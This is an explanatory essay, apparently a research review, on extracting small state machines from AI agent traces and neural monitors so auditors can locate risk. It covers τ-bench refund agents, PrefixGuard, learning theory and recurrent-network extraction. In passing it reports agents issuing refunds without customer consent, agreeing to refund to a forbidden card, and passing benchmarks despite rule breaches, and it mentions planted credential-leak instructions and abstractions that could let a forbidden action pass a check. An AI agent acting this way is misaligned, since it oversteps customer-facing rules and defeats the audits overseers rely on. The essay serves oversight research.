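# Can the behaviour of AI agents be summarised by small state machines that show auditors where the risk lies?

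## The question and the ideas it rests on

An AI agent is a large language model together with software, called the harness, that lets the model act. The agent reads a request, calls a tool such as a database query or a payment function, reads the result, and continues until the job ends. Every run leaves a record, and an organisation that runs agents at scale collects far more records than anyone can read. A finite automaton, or state machine, is a model of a process that is always in one of a fixed number of states, where each event either moves it to another state or leaves it where it is. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked. The question is whether a state machine can summarise an agent's behaviour, or what a neural network has learned from that behaviour, in a few states that differ in risk and that a human auditor can understand.

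### A refund agent and its diagram

Customer service is a convenient example. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an online shop in which an agent handles returns, exchanges and cancellations for customers played by a second language model. The shop has 500 users, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which change the database. The agent also receives a written rulebook, which the paper calls the "policy", a word that has another meaning below. The rulebook, reprinted in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), requires the agent to establish the customer's identity at the start and, before any return, to list the details and get an explicit yes.

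*LifeMem* (2026), a paper on how agents reuse experience, includes a short, complete run. A customer gives his name and zip code and asks to return an electric kettle and a wall clock, with the refund going to a credit card. The agent looks up his user ID, fetches the order, and calls the return tool with the two item numbers and the card. It then tells him that the return is under way, and he thanks it.

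That whole record of messages, tool calls and replies from the environment is a trace. A prefix is the part of the trace up to a given step. For example, the prefix after the second tool call contains the request, the lookup and the order details, but not how the run ends. The agent's policy is the learned rule by which it chooses its next action. This rule is encoded in the model's weights, not written down by anyone, and the harness affects the actions it produces. A monitor is a separate model that reads prefixes as they grow and scores how risky the run is.

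An automaton cannot take free text as input, so a person or an algorithm must first map each step to a symbol from a finite list, the event alphabet. The refund agent needs only four symbols: *identify*, *read*, *yes* (the customer approves a listed action) and *refund*. This mapping leaves out the kettle, the card number and the customer's tone. One can then draw a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) over these four events, a machine in which each state and event lead to exactly one next state. In the toy version below, each row gives a state, the state that follows it after each event, and an invented risk.

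| State | *identify* | *read* | *yes* | *refund* | State risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Identified | Start | Start | Unapproved | 0.25 |
| Identified | Identified | Identified | Approved | Unapproved | 0.22 |
| Approved | Approved | Approved | Approved | Refunded | 0.10 |
| Refunded | Refunded | Refunded | Approved | Unapproved | 0.04 |
| Unapproved | Unapproved | Unapproved | Unapproved | Unapproved | 0.45 |

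State risk is the share of prefixes ending in a given state that are followed by the bad outcome, which here is a failed task. The kettle run begins in Start, moves to Identified at the lookup, stays there while the agent reads the order, and moves to Unapproved at the refund, because the trace printed in *LifeMem* goes straight from the order details to the return.

Given a thousand such runs, an auditor could start by counting those that enter Unapproved, then pull out a dozen and look at what happened just before. She could also identify risks that a list of suspicious actions cannot capture, since the same refund call is fine from Approved but not from Identified. *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a test of agents that do office work, supports this. An automated auditor that looked at actions one at a time caught few of the risks, while one that took the accumulated state into account caught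 substantially more, whichever language model did the auditing. *Agents as Software* (2026) bases its proposal for runtime checks on the same idea and defines the runtime state as a compact representation of the prefix. Its example is the total that a customer has spent over several purchases. A five-state machine could not add up that total, though it could record "over budget" if some event signalled it.

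The toy machine came from the rulebook and required no data. Researchers want to know whether an algorithm can find a similar machine in the traces, or in a monitor, when nobody has supplied the states in advance.

### Compact, risk-separating, legible

The wording of the question comes from *PrefixGuard* (2026), in which Huang, Hu and colleagues at the University of Liverpool train a monitor and a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) on the same agent traces. In the May 2026 version, they held in the review of related work and in an appendix that finite-state inspection is reliable only when the automaton is "compact and risk-separating". They added that their audit was not a study of human interpretability. Neither adjective covers whether a person can use the machine, so legibility has to be treated as a separate property. The version of 25 September 2026 describes the DFA as "compact,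 risk-labeled", which is a weaker condition because every state can have a risk label even when the risk values are all close together.

An automaton is compact if it has few states, though there is no sharp limit. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, call machines with 7 to 43 states compact, and the average numbers of states in *PrefixGuard* range from 5 to about 32. An automaton is risk-separating if its states differ clearly in state risk on data that wasn't used to build it. It is legible if an auditor can tell what a state stands for and what leads into and out of it, and can act on that knowledge, so legibility has to be judged by people.

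A state machine can be compact and easy to read without showing where the risk lies. The smallest possible machine has one state, and every event loops back to it. The risk of that state equals the overall failure rate, so the machine can't distinguish riskier behaviour from safer behaviour.

The prefix tree is at the other extreme, with a separate node for every distinct sequence of events. A thousand runs of ten events each can produce up to 10,000 nodes besides the root, and with four symbols there are over a million possible sequences of ten. If enough runs pass through each node, the tree separates risk as finely as the alphabet allows, but it is too large for an auditor to read. With few runs per node, the separation is also unreliable, because a node that only one run visited has an estimated risk of exactly 0 or 1, and the next run to arrive there may end either way. The usual remedy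 is state merging, which starts from the prefix tree and joins nodes that pass a similarity test, so that each remaining state pools many prefixes. The test differs between methods. Cho and colleagues join all nodes that the same event leads into, while Huang and colleagues join nodes with statistically compatible risks.

A machine may also be easy to read but uninformative about risk. Cho and colleagues draw a six-state diagram of an airline customer-service agent from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, using symbols that record only who is speaking and whether the step is text or a tool call. Its two loops, one between tool calls and their results and one between agent and customer, are easy for a newcomer to follow. But the rule for merging states ignores outcomes, so any difference in risk between the six states would be a coincidence, or would at least have to be measured afterwards.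 The same runs yield 18 states once each tool gets its own symbol, so a state count may be an extraction artefact, a product of the method's choices rather than the agent's behaviour.

An auditor should worry most about a machine that is small and separates high-risk states from low-risk ones, but whose events mean nothing to her. In *PrefixGuard*, a neural network sorts the agent's steps into 16 or 32 symbols, depending on the benchmark. The symbols have no preset meaning, and different actions may share one. If she learns that event 7 leads to a state with a risk of 0.9, she has a warning but no explanation. She has to go back to the original trace to find out what the agent did, as the authors do when they interpret their own diagrams.

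### What the automaton describes

If an algorithm had produced the toy machine, the arrow from Identified to Unapproved could be a claim about any of three objects.

The state machine could describe the agent's policy. If so, the agent is disposed to refund without asking, and will do so with customers it has not yet met. To support this claim, a researcher would have to test the agent in new situations and find that it still follows the arrows.

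An arrow in the machine could describe the log, in which case it means only that some recorded runs took that path. Cho and colleagues say explicitly that their machine recovers which events directly followed which in the observed traces, not the automaton that generated them. They cite a 1967 theorem by E. Mark Gold, which rules out identifying the generating automaton from positive examples alone, that is, from runs that occurred, with no list of runs that could not occur. Their measure of fit, replay fitness, is the share of a trace's events for which the machine has an arrow. This is a lenient test on its own, since a one-state machine with a loop for every event gets a perfect score, so they also check that their machines reject traces whose events they have shuffled.

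Or the arrow could describe a monitor's judgement, meaning that the monitor's score goes up when a refund comes at that point. The automaton is then measured by its fidelity, which is how closely it reproduces the neural model's outputs, so an automaton with high fidelity to a poor monitor also reproduces the monitor's mistakes.

The boundaries can be unclear within a single study. Huang and colleagues build their DFA from the log and its outcome labels, using events that the monitor learned, and then compare it with the monitor's alerts. High fidelity there shows that two models trained on the same labels agree, but not that the DFA reveals how the network works. An auditor approving an agent for next month's customers needs something close to a description of the policy, which a log provides only to the extent that next month resembles the month it recorded.

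### A failed task and a harmful one

The invented risks in the table treat a failed task as the bad outcome. In τ-bench, a run succeeds if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent's messages contain the required information. The score does not depend on how the agent got there. Yao and colleagues note that an agent can therefore break the rules by issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still score a success. On a strict reading of the rules, this happens in the kettle run. If the bad outcome were instead "a refund without proper consent", the states and arrows would stay the same, but the state risk of Unapproved would rise from 0.45 to 1, because every prefix that ends there already contains such a refund.

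Estimates of how often agents' successful runs break rules range from 8% to 83%. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three models on τ-bench and had GPT-5 check the full transcripts against the rules. Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes contained at least one violation. GPT-5 was also one of the three models tested. The violations include misquoted rules and unanswered questions, so these percentages don't measure damage. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) presents AgentPex, a checking tool that found a breach of procedure in 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet traces (83%) with a perfect score on τ²-bench. Huang and colleagues, who test only five rules on tool use, flag 21 of 265 successful runs (8%). The studies tested different agents, but the gap probably has more to do with how many rules each checker enforces and how strictly.

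Some breaches come much closer to harm than others. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a τ²-bench run in which a customer returned a tablet and asked for the $989.70 to be refunded to a Mastercard. The customer had paid with a gift card, and the rules allowed refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card on file. The agent agreed to use the Mastercard anyway. Separate software checked the agent's proposed tool call, rejected it and gave the agent the reason. The run then finished correctly.

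An agent can just as easily fail without causing harm. One that cannot solve a problem and passes the customer to a human may fail the benchmark's task but hurt nobody. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which studies rule violations during benign work requests, includes whole groups of tasks that an agent cannot complete without breaking a rule. Labelling those runs by completion would produce a diagram that shows obeying the rule as the riskiest state.

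Harm has to be defined separately from task failure. *HazardAuditor* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, counts a trace as unsafe if and only if at least one tool call, or one thing the agent produced, amounts to an unauthorised action, whether or not the call succeeds. When an agent comes across a planted instruction to leak credentials, its trace is safe if the agent refuses and unsafe if it tries to send them, even if the network blocks the attempt. Safety labels are scarce. Of the nine labelled datasets on which Cho and colleagues predict outcomes, only ATBench labels safety, and the rest record whether the task succeeded. So in most of the evidence, a high-risk state is one from which agents tend to fail the task, and showing that they do damage there requires further argument.

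### Reading the scores

Ten runs are enough to show how the usual measures work. Two of them fail and eight succeed. A monitor scores each run, and when the runs are ranked from riskiest to safest, the failures come first and fourth.

AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, measures how concentrated failures are at the top of the ranking. Precision is the share of flagged runs that fail. With ten runs and failures ranked first and fourth, precision is 1/1 at the first failure and 2/4 at the second. The average of the two, 0.75, is the AUPRC in the form that Huang and colleagues use. A random ranking scores about the share of runs that fail, here 0.2. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen failure ranks above a randomly chosen success. The first failure ranks above all eight successes and the second above six, so the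 AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875, against 0.5 for a random ranking. *Willful Disobedience* reports that one of AgentPex's compliance scores ranks τ²-bench failures with an AUROC of 0.68, so rule-breaking of that kind is a fairly weak guide to failure.

The two measures diverge when failures are rare. If each success is replaced with ten copies, so that 2 runs out of 82 fail, the AUROC stays at 0.875. But the second failure now ranks 22nd, behind twenty false leads, and the AUPRC drops to about 0.55. That drop matters to an auditor who has time to read only the top of the list, and the AUROC does not show it. AUPRC values from different datasets also can't be compared without knowing the base rate. In *PrefixGuard*'s τ²-bench test data alone, the share of risky prefixes ranges from 8.7% to 43.4%, depending on whether "risky" means failure within three more steps or at any later point.

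A ranking becomes an alarm once someone sets a threshold. If the monitor alerts on the top four runs, it catches both failures but also alerts on two of the eight successes, a false-alarm rate of 25%. If it alerts only on the top run, the false-alarm rate is zero, but it misses one failure. The rate is calculated over runs, not steps, so a single alert anywhere before the end of a long successful run makes the whole run a false alarm. A DFA assigns the same risk to all prefixes that reach the same state. Five states therefore allow at most five different scores, and any threshold triggers an alert for either all the prefixes in a state or none of them.

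Fidelity measures how closely the automaton matches the monitor, regardless of which runs actually failed. Suppose the monitor alerts on its four top-ranked runs, as before, and a DFA alerts on the runs that the monitor ranked first, second, third and fifth. The two agree on eight of the ten runs. Huang and colleagues compute fidelity from the alerts alone: three of the DFA's four alerts match the monitor's, and three of the monitor's four match the DFA's, which gives 0.75. Despite this agreement, the DFA catches only one of the two failures that the monitor catches, because the fourth-ranked run was a failure and the fifth-ranked run was a success.

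## What theory says about small automata and what they can capture

### When two prefixes belong in the same state

After reading a prefix of an event sequence, a finite automaton keeps only its current state. Two prefixes can therefore lead to the same state only if the difference between them never matters afterwards. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, which dates from the late 1950s, makes this condition exact for any set L of event sequences, such as all traces that break a certain rule. Two prefixes w and v are equivalent if, for every sequence z, wz belongs to L exactly when vz does. The theorem states that a finite automaton can recognise L if and only if this equivalence sorts the prefixes into finitely many classes. The smallest such automaton is unique and has one state per class. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) uses the theorem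 as a starting point.

Suppose the refund agent's only events are *read*, *yes* and *refund*, and every refund needs its own *yes* since the previous refund. L contains all the sequences that break this rule.

| Class of prefixes | Examples | Nothing added | *refund* added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval pending | the empty prefix; *read*; *yes, refund* | rule kept | rule broken |
| Approval pending | *yes*; *read, yes*; *yes, yes* | rule kept | rule kept |
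| Rule already broken | *refund*; *yes, refund, refund* | rule broken | rule broken |

No two rows have the same results, so the machine needs at least three states. Three are enough, because the current class and the next event always determine the next class. Every prefix, whether it has two events or 500, ends in one of these three states.

If customers could save up approvals without limit, no finite automaton could check the rule. Six refunds in a row would break the rule after five unused approvals but not after six. The same holds for every other number, so each count of unused approvals is a separate class. Capping unused approvals at ten would reduce the total to twelve states. According to Vardhan's forum post *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents*, the same condition applies to agents that act on what they observe, so an agent with bounded internal memory can implement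 only behaviour that has finitely many classes.

The number of classes also depends on which outcome the auditor cares about. In the five-state toy machine, Identified and Refunded lead to Unapproved after the same continuations, so a machine that only had to detect refunds without consent could merge them and would need only four states. But their invented risks of task failure are 0.22 and 0.04, so a machine that tracks the risk of task failure has to keep them separate.

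For risk, we replace the yes-or-no question "is wz in L?" with the probability of the bad outcome given the prefix wz. Two prefixes then share a state if they have the same probability after every continuation that can follow both. Having the same risk now is not enough. Suppose two prefixes both have a risk of 0.2, but the agent has checked the order in only one of them. If a refund would raise the risk to 0.6 only for the prefix without the check, the two belong in different states.

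### Why a small machine is an approximation

Two different histories rarely leave a language model with exactly the same chance of failure, unless something forces the two chances to be equal, for example when both runs are already certain to fail. The model rereads much of the earlier conversation before each action, so its behaviour can depend on details from many steps back.

Even if two prefixes have the same true risk, their failure rates in a log will usually differ. If the true risk is 20% and fifty runs pass through each prefix, the two groups will contain the same number of failures only about one time in ten. A method that merged prefixes only when their observed rates were exactly equal would therefore produce something close to the prefix tree.

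Practical methods therefore merge states within a tolerance. In the September version of *PrefixGuard*, Huang and colleagues treat two nodes as compatible if their observed risks differ by no more than about 1.36 × (1/√n + 1/√m) and the same holds after every event that follows both. Here n and m are the numbers of prefixes at each node. With 100 prefixes at each node, the allowed difference is 0.27, so a node with a 5% failure rate can join one with a 30% failure rate. With 10,000 at each, it's 0.027. The same agent can therefore appear to have more states just because the log is longer.

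With a tolerance, the same log can also produce more than one machine. If risks may differ by up to 0.07, a node at 0.10 can join one at 0.15, and the node at 0.15 can join one at 0.20, but the nodes at 0.10 and 0.20 are too far apart to join each other. The resulting states therefore depend on which pair the algorithm considers first. Huang and colleagues start with the node that has the most prefixes, which is sensible, but another order could produce a different machine. Cho and colleagues' merging rule compares events instead of risks, so it needs no tolerance, and the size of the alphabet limits the number of states.

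### Learning from examples and learning from queries

Gold's 1967 theorem concerns a learner that sees only members of a target set, one at a time, and eventually sees every member. The learner succeeds if its guesses settle on a correct description of the set after finitely many examples. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every set in a class that contains all finite sets and at least one infinite set. The sets that finite automata recognise form such a class.

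To see why, imagine a log in which every run so far contains one approved refund. The agent may never make a second refund in a run, or it may be able to make any number. If the learner always guesses that the limit is the largest number it has seen in a run, an unlucky order of examples can force it to revise the guess to two, then three, and so on without end. If it guesses "any number" at some point and the true limit is the largest number it had already seen, no later example will contradict that guess.

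An auditor's log differs from this setting in two ways. It shows how often events occur, so the auditor can infer that an event is rare under the conditions of the log, but not that it is impossible. It may also label runs as failures or successes. But the same events can come before a failure in one run and a success in the next, so she can only estimate the risk of failure after each sequence. Gold showed in 1978 that, even with consistent labels, finding the smallest automaton that fits a set of positive and negative examples is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. State merging finds a small automaton, but not always the smallest.

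Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, uses two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a sequence belongs to L. An equivalence query submits a candidate automaton, and the reply either confirms it or gives a counterexample, which is a sequence that the candidate classifies wrongly. L* keeps a table with prefixes as rows and continuations as columns, and treats prefixes with identical rows as one state.

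For the consent rule, L* begins with a single column, "nothing added". Membership queries show that *refund* on its own breaks the rule, while the empty prefix, *read* and *yes* do not. The first candidate therefore has two states, and any refund leads to the "broken" one. The equivalence query returns the counterexample *yes, refund*. The empty prefix and *yes* have identical rows, but a refund breaks the rule after the empty prefix and not after *yes*, so L* adds a column for *refund*. The two rows now differ, which creates the third state, and the next equivalence query confirms the machine. In general, L* finds the minimal automaton with at most as many equivalence queries as the automaton has states. The number of membership queries grows polynomially with the number of states, the alphabet size and the length of the longest counterexample.

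An auditor who has only logs can make neither membership nor equivalence queries. She can look up a sequence that occurred, but she can't find out about one that didn't, and nobody can confirm that her machine is right. With access to the agent in a test environment, she could imitate a membership query by placing a chosen history in the agent's context and letting it continue. She would have to repeat this many times to estimate frequencies, because the model samples its actions. A monitor is easier to query because it returns a score for any prefix she chooses, and researchers have applied L* to trained networks for this reason, but she would still need a way to answer equivalence queries.

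### Comparing an automaton with a recurrent network

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each symbol. *PrefixGuard*'s main monitor, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), is one such network. When Weiss and colleagues adapted L* to recurrent networks, they considered an exact equivalence query "likely to be intractable". In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) worked out how hard it is to compare these networks with finite state machines.

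The networks are language models, which assign a weight to a sequence by multiplying the values they give to its successive symbols. The strongest negative results apply to networks with a single hidden layer, rational numbers of unlimited precision, and the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero. Under these narrow conditions, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a network and a probabilistic automaton assign the same weight to every sequence, so no algorithm can compute a distance between them.

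The proof needs only a one-state automaton and a one-letter alphabet, so keeping the automaton small doesn't make the problem easier. The network simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and its weights match the automaton's for as long as the simulated program keeps running. A method for deciding equivalence could therefore also decide whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

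One of the undecidable problems is whether an ordinary DFA accepts any sequence whose weight under the network reaches a given threshold. An auditor might similarly want to know whether any trace of a certain shape could set off a monitor's alarm. The theorem concerns sequence weights, not risk scores, so it does not settle the auditor's question, but it is a reason not to expect a general method for answering it.

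Even when the comparison is limited to sequences below a given length, testing equivalence is EXP-hard if the limit is written in binary. This means it is at least as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time.

The results are better for consistent networks, whose weights over all sequences form a probability distribution. For these, with any computable activation function, an algorithm can decide whether the two models' weights for some sequence differ by more than a chosen threshold c. It lists sequences until those listed account for at least 1 − c of the probability under both models. No remaining sequence can then have a weight above c under either model, so its two weights can't differ by more than c. The problem is still NP-hard when sequence length is limited. Marzouk and de la Higuera argue that the hardness extends to GRUs and to networks that store each number in as few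 as two bits.

Real monitors store their numbers with finite precision. If such a monitor reads symbols from a finite alphabet, it has finitely many hidden states, and some DFA reproduces it exactly. That DFA may be too large to be useful to an auditor. A GRU with 64 hidden units of 32 bits each has up to 2^2048 possible hidden states, a number with 617 digits. Many of these may be unreachable or equivalent, but nothing guarantees that only a few dozen remain.

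In practice, researchers estimate fidelity from samples. If the DFA and the monitor agree on the alarm in every one of 1,000 independently drawn traces, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about 0.3% of traces from the same source. The estimate does not cover traces from a different source, such as somebody trying to trick the agent.

### Agents with a buffer, a stack or unlimited storage

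The language model inside an agent is much larger than such a monitor. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats the model as a source of random choices, without analysing its internals, and looks at the memory that the harness lets the agent carry from one step to the next. The agent and its environment together produce a probability distribution over traces, and the kind of memory limits which traces are possible. The paper's example is an agent that has to book a flight to London for under $500.

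| Memory between steps | Traces that can occur | The booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Regular: a finite automaton can recognise them | Fills in destination, date and budget, then books |
| A stack, where the last item in is the first out | Context-free: an automaton with a stack can recognise them | Interrupts the booking to check a calendar, then returns to the booking |
| Unlimited, readable and writable anywhere | Recursively enumerable: a program can list them, but may be unable to rule one out | Keeps searching, taking notes and rereading them |

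The same software can belong in different rows depending on its settings. An agent that alternates reasoning with tool calls may fit a finite automaton if the harness restricts it to a fixed window of recent history, but not if it can store unlimited notes and reread any of them. Several agents with bounded memory still form a finite system, though their state counts multiply. If they share unlimited storage, they can together simulate a Turing machine. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) also matches common agent designs to levels of this hierarchy, based on their patterns of inference.

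Most deployed agents have step limits and finite context windows, which puts them in the bounded row if they have no growing store outside the prompt. A bounded agent can still have an enormous number of possible configurations. For a context window of 100,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible contents is about 470,000 digits long. To fit the diagram on a page, someone has to map huge numbers of these configurations to a single state.

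Koohestani and colleagues give a condition, which they call "exact for control", under which this mapping preserves the set of possible traces. Whenever two configurations share an abstract state, every input must allow the same actions from both and lead to the same next abstract states. This resembles the Myhill–Nerode condition, but it concerns only which moves the harness permits. Two configurations may both permit a refund while the model issues one in 1% of cases in the first and 60% in the second. A machine can therefore meet the condition and still have states that group high-risk configurations with low-risk ones.

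A coarser mapping can create paths that no real run could follow. If we merged Identified and Approved in the toy machine, a refund from the merged state would sometimes lead to Refunded and sometimes to Unapproved. The diagram would then include a path where the agent identifies the customer, refunds without asking and arrives in Refunded, as if the customer had approved. Koohestani and colleagues suggest splitting states whenever a check on the model reveals a path like this.

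Leaving out a relevant variable is more dangerous because the diagram may show no path to a harm that can occur. If *refund* is a single symbol, a refund to the original gift card looks the same as one to a Mastercard that the rules exclude. An agent that regularly makes the forbidden refund could then pass a check run on the machine.

A finite model is useful because software can calculate with it. For example, software could compute the probability that the booking agent makes a booking without the user's confirmation, provided the transition probabilities are right and the tools still behave as they did when those probabilities were estimated. No general method can answer such questions for agents with unlimited storage, so an analyst has to limit the length of the runs or use a finite abstraction.

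### A ceiling on any monitor's score

Some prefixes that lead to failure are indistinguishable from prefixes of successful runs, however detailed the alphabet. The May 2026 version of *PrefixGuard*, by Huang and colleagues, derives the highest AUPRC that any monitor can expect in that situation. Let r be the share of all prefixes that are risky, and let π be the share of risky prefixes that show visible evidence of the risk. The other risky prefixes look exactly like safe ones.

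Take 1,000 prefixes with r = 0.1 and π = 0.5. Of the 100 risky prefixes, 50 show evidence, and the best possible monitor ranks those 50 at the top. Precision is 1 up to that point, which contributes 0.5 to the area. The remaining 950 prefixes include 50 risky ones that the monitor can't pick out, so their order is a matter of luck. Halfway through them, the monitor has found about 75 risky prefixes among 525, a precision of 0.14, and by the end precision has fallen to 0.10. This long tail adds only about 0.10, for a ceiling of 0.60. The general formula is:

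A(π, r) = π + [r(1 − π) / (1 − πr)] × [(1 − π) + (π(1 − r) / (1 − πr)) × ln(1/(πr))]

The first term, π, is the area from the visible cases, and the rest is the tail. In the example, the tail is 0.0526 × (0.5 + 0.474 × 3.00), or 0.101. The ceiling falls to r, the score of a random ranking, as π approaches 0, and is 1 when π = 1.

Huang and colleagues also use the formula in reverse to calculate the smallest π that would have allowed their GRU monitor's score. Here a prefix counts as risky if the run fails within three more steps.

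| Benchmark | Type of task | r | GRU's AUPRC | Smallest possible π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Web browsing | 0.363 | 0.900 | 0.776 |
| τ²-bench | Customer service | 0.089 | 0.696 | 0.621 |
| SkillsBench | Coding | 0.092 | 0.533 | 0.430 |
| TerminalBench | Command line | 0.070 | 0.557 | 0.478 |

WebArena's high score partly reflects its high share of risky prefixes. With π = 0.5, the ceiling would be 0.76 at WebArena's r, compared with 0.60 when r is 0.1. The last column contains lower bounds, so more of the failures may be visible than the GRU used. In a separate statistical probe, failed and successful prefixes on τ²-bench and TerminalBench were easy to tell apart, so Huang and colleagues conclude that the lower scores there don't mean the failures are hidden. They caution that the probe's estimates depend on its setup. In the version of 25 September 2026, they compare their warning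 scores with the share of risky prefixes instead of this ceiling, but the change doesn't affect the mathematics.

The ceiling is the same for automata and neural monitors, whatever their size. The ideal ranking in the example has only two groups, prefixes with visible evidence and all the others. A two-state automaton that separated them would score 0.55 or 0.60, depending on how the calculation treats ties, but it would need an alphabet in which the evidence appears as an event. If the evidence takes many forms or combines events spread over many steps, the automaton will need more symbols or states.

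## Experiments on small recurrent networks and game-playing policies

### Languages with a known answer

Researchers need to know the right automaton beforehand to check whether an extraction method finds it. The standard test cases are the seven Tomita languages, which date from 1982. Each is a set of sequences of 0s and 1s that a small DFA can recognise. Researchers train a recurrent network to accept the sequences in one set and reject all others, extract an automaton from the network, and compare it with the smallest correct one.

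| Language | Sequences it contains | States in the smallest DFA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only 1s | 2 |
| 2 | "10" repeated any number of times | 3 |
| 3 | No odd run of 0s after an odd run of 1s | 5 |
| 4 | No three 0s in a row | 4 |
| 5 | An even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 |
| 6 | Numbers of 0s and 1s that differ by a multiple of 3 | 3 |
| 7 | A run of 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s (any run may be empty) | 5 |

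For Tomita language 4, three of the four states record whether the sequence so far ends in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s, and the fourth records that three 0s in a row have already occurred. Agent traces are much harder to summarise. The Tomita languages have only two symbols, and the same sequence always has the same label, so each state either accepts or rejects and none has an intermediate risk such as 0.3. A method that fails on these languages is unlikely to work on agents, but one that succeeds may still fail on agents.

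A recurrent network's hidden state is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Early extraction methods divide this space into cells and treat each cell as one state of a state machine. Watrous and Kuhn, in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, trained networks on simple languages of 0s and 1s and were among the early researchers to extract automata from them. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, describe a method that Omlin and Giles published in 1996. The method divides the range of each hidden number into equal intervals to form the cells. It then starts from the network's initial hidden state, tries each possible next symbol, and records which cell the resulting hidden state falls into. It repeats this from each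 new cell, using the first hidden state that reached the cell to represent it, until it finds no new cells.

Omlin and Giles used networks whose hidden state consisted of eight numbers, so splitting each number's range in half produced 256 cells. With 50 numbers, the same split produces about 10^15. Clustering avoids this because it groups only the hidden states that the network visits, but the researcher usually has to choose the number of clusters. With either method, the researcher divides the space before knowing which hidden states lead to the same behaviour.

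### Can the division create the states?

Kolen's 1994 paper *Fool's Gold* argued that such methods can produce illusory automata. Two hidden states should count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs after every possible continuation, and closeness in space does not guarantee this. Kolen specified a three-unit network that receives no input and outputs A or B at each step. He started it from 1,000 points, all within 0.01 of their common centre. At first every point output A, and one step later every point output B. By the seventh step the points lay on both sides of the boundary between the two outputs, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region that the network visits. However finely a researcher divides the space of hidden states into cells, a cell containing such points will eventually seem to lead to several different states for no visible reason.

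Kolen's other example is a white dot on a spinning wheel. An observer checks the wheel at regular intervals and writes down "l" or "r", depending on which side of a line the dot is on. The notes contain runs of r followed by runs of l of almost the same length. If the observer collects such notes from wheels of every speed, no finite automaton can describe the set, because the number of l's depends on the number of r's, which has no limit. Describing it takes an automaton with a stack. If the observer adds a third region in the middle, even a stack isn't enough, although the wheels haven't changed.

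Both examples are artificial. Nobody trained the network, and the wheel needs a stack only when the observer pools notes from wheels of all speeds. A single wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three kinds of r-and-l pair. Kolen therefore showed that the observer's division can create complexity, but not how often this happens in trained networks. Observers make much the same choice when they pick the event alphabet for an agent's logs. The state machine for Cho and colleagues' airline agent grew from six states to 18 when each tool got its own symbol.

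Kolen accepted one use of extraction. If an engineer trains a network only to design an automaton, and then discards the network, its internal dynamics don't matter. An auditor who wants a working alarm is in a similar position, since she can test the automaton on new runs and ignore how it was produced. But the objection still applies if she wants to know what the monitor itself computes.

Some researchers responded by building discrete states into the network. Das and Mozer added a clustering step to training, on the assumption that the true state belongs to a finite set and that noise has blurred it. In *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022) give the network a fixed number of learnable points and push its hidden state towards one of them after every symbol. When the push was strong enough, their network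 for Tomita language 1 used only as many of its ten points as the smallest DFA has states. An organisation could use this method on a monitor that it trains itself, but not on a language model that it buys from somebody else.

### Asking the network instead

Weiss and colleagues use ordinary networks but a different method, the L* algorithm. Its membership queries only require running a sequence through the network. Equivalence queries are harder, so they compare the DFA that L* produces with a second approximation of the network, a division of the hidden space that begins as a single cell. A program explores both approximations in parallel until they classify some sequence differently, then runs that sequence through the network. If the DFA was wrong, L* uses the sequence as a counterexample to enlarge the DFA. If the cells were wrong, the program splits one of them. The search ends when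 the approximations agree or the time runs out.

This answers much of Kolen's objection. L* separates two states only if some continuation makes the network's outputs differ, so a bad division of the hidden space can't add a state to the DFA, though it can still end the search too early. Weiss and colleagues ran 54 trials on networks trained on randomly generated automata. In 36 of them the method recovered exactly the language the network had been trained on, but in one it stopped at a two-state machine that matched the network poorly.

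On the Tomita languages, the method found the correct automaton every time in under two seconds. For networks trained on random ten-state automata with three symbols, it usually returned an automaton with 10 or 11 states that agreed with the network on at least 99.8% of sampled sequences, including sequences of 1,000 symbols. One of these extractions had reached 155 states when it hit the 30-second time limit. On the same networks, the older grid method often produced more than 60,000 states and was still incomplete after 1,000 seconds.

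The method also found mistakes in networks that looked perfect. Weiss and colleagues trained one network to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples correctly. Within seconds, the search found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The DFA then grew to 134 states, and its accuracy on the training set was close to random guessing. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small DFA could represent what this network had learned.

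Another network learned to check whether parentheses were balanced, with 100% accuracy on its training set of about 44,600 sequences. No finite automaton can check unlimited nesting, so L* repeatedly proposed a DFA that was correct to a certain depth and then received a counterexample one level deeper. After several rounds, the search for counterexamples found an unbalanced sequence that the network accepted. Random sampling reached only two levels of nesting and never found the error.

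If the extracted DFA keeps growing, that can therefore warn an auditor about a problem with the monitor. It isn't proof, because L* doesn't tolerate noise and a few erratic answers can also enlarge the DFA. The method also works only if the monitor reads a finite set of symbols and always gives the same answer to the same prefix.

### Merging states, and training for longer

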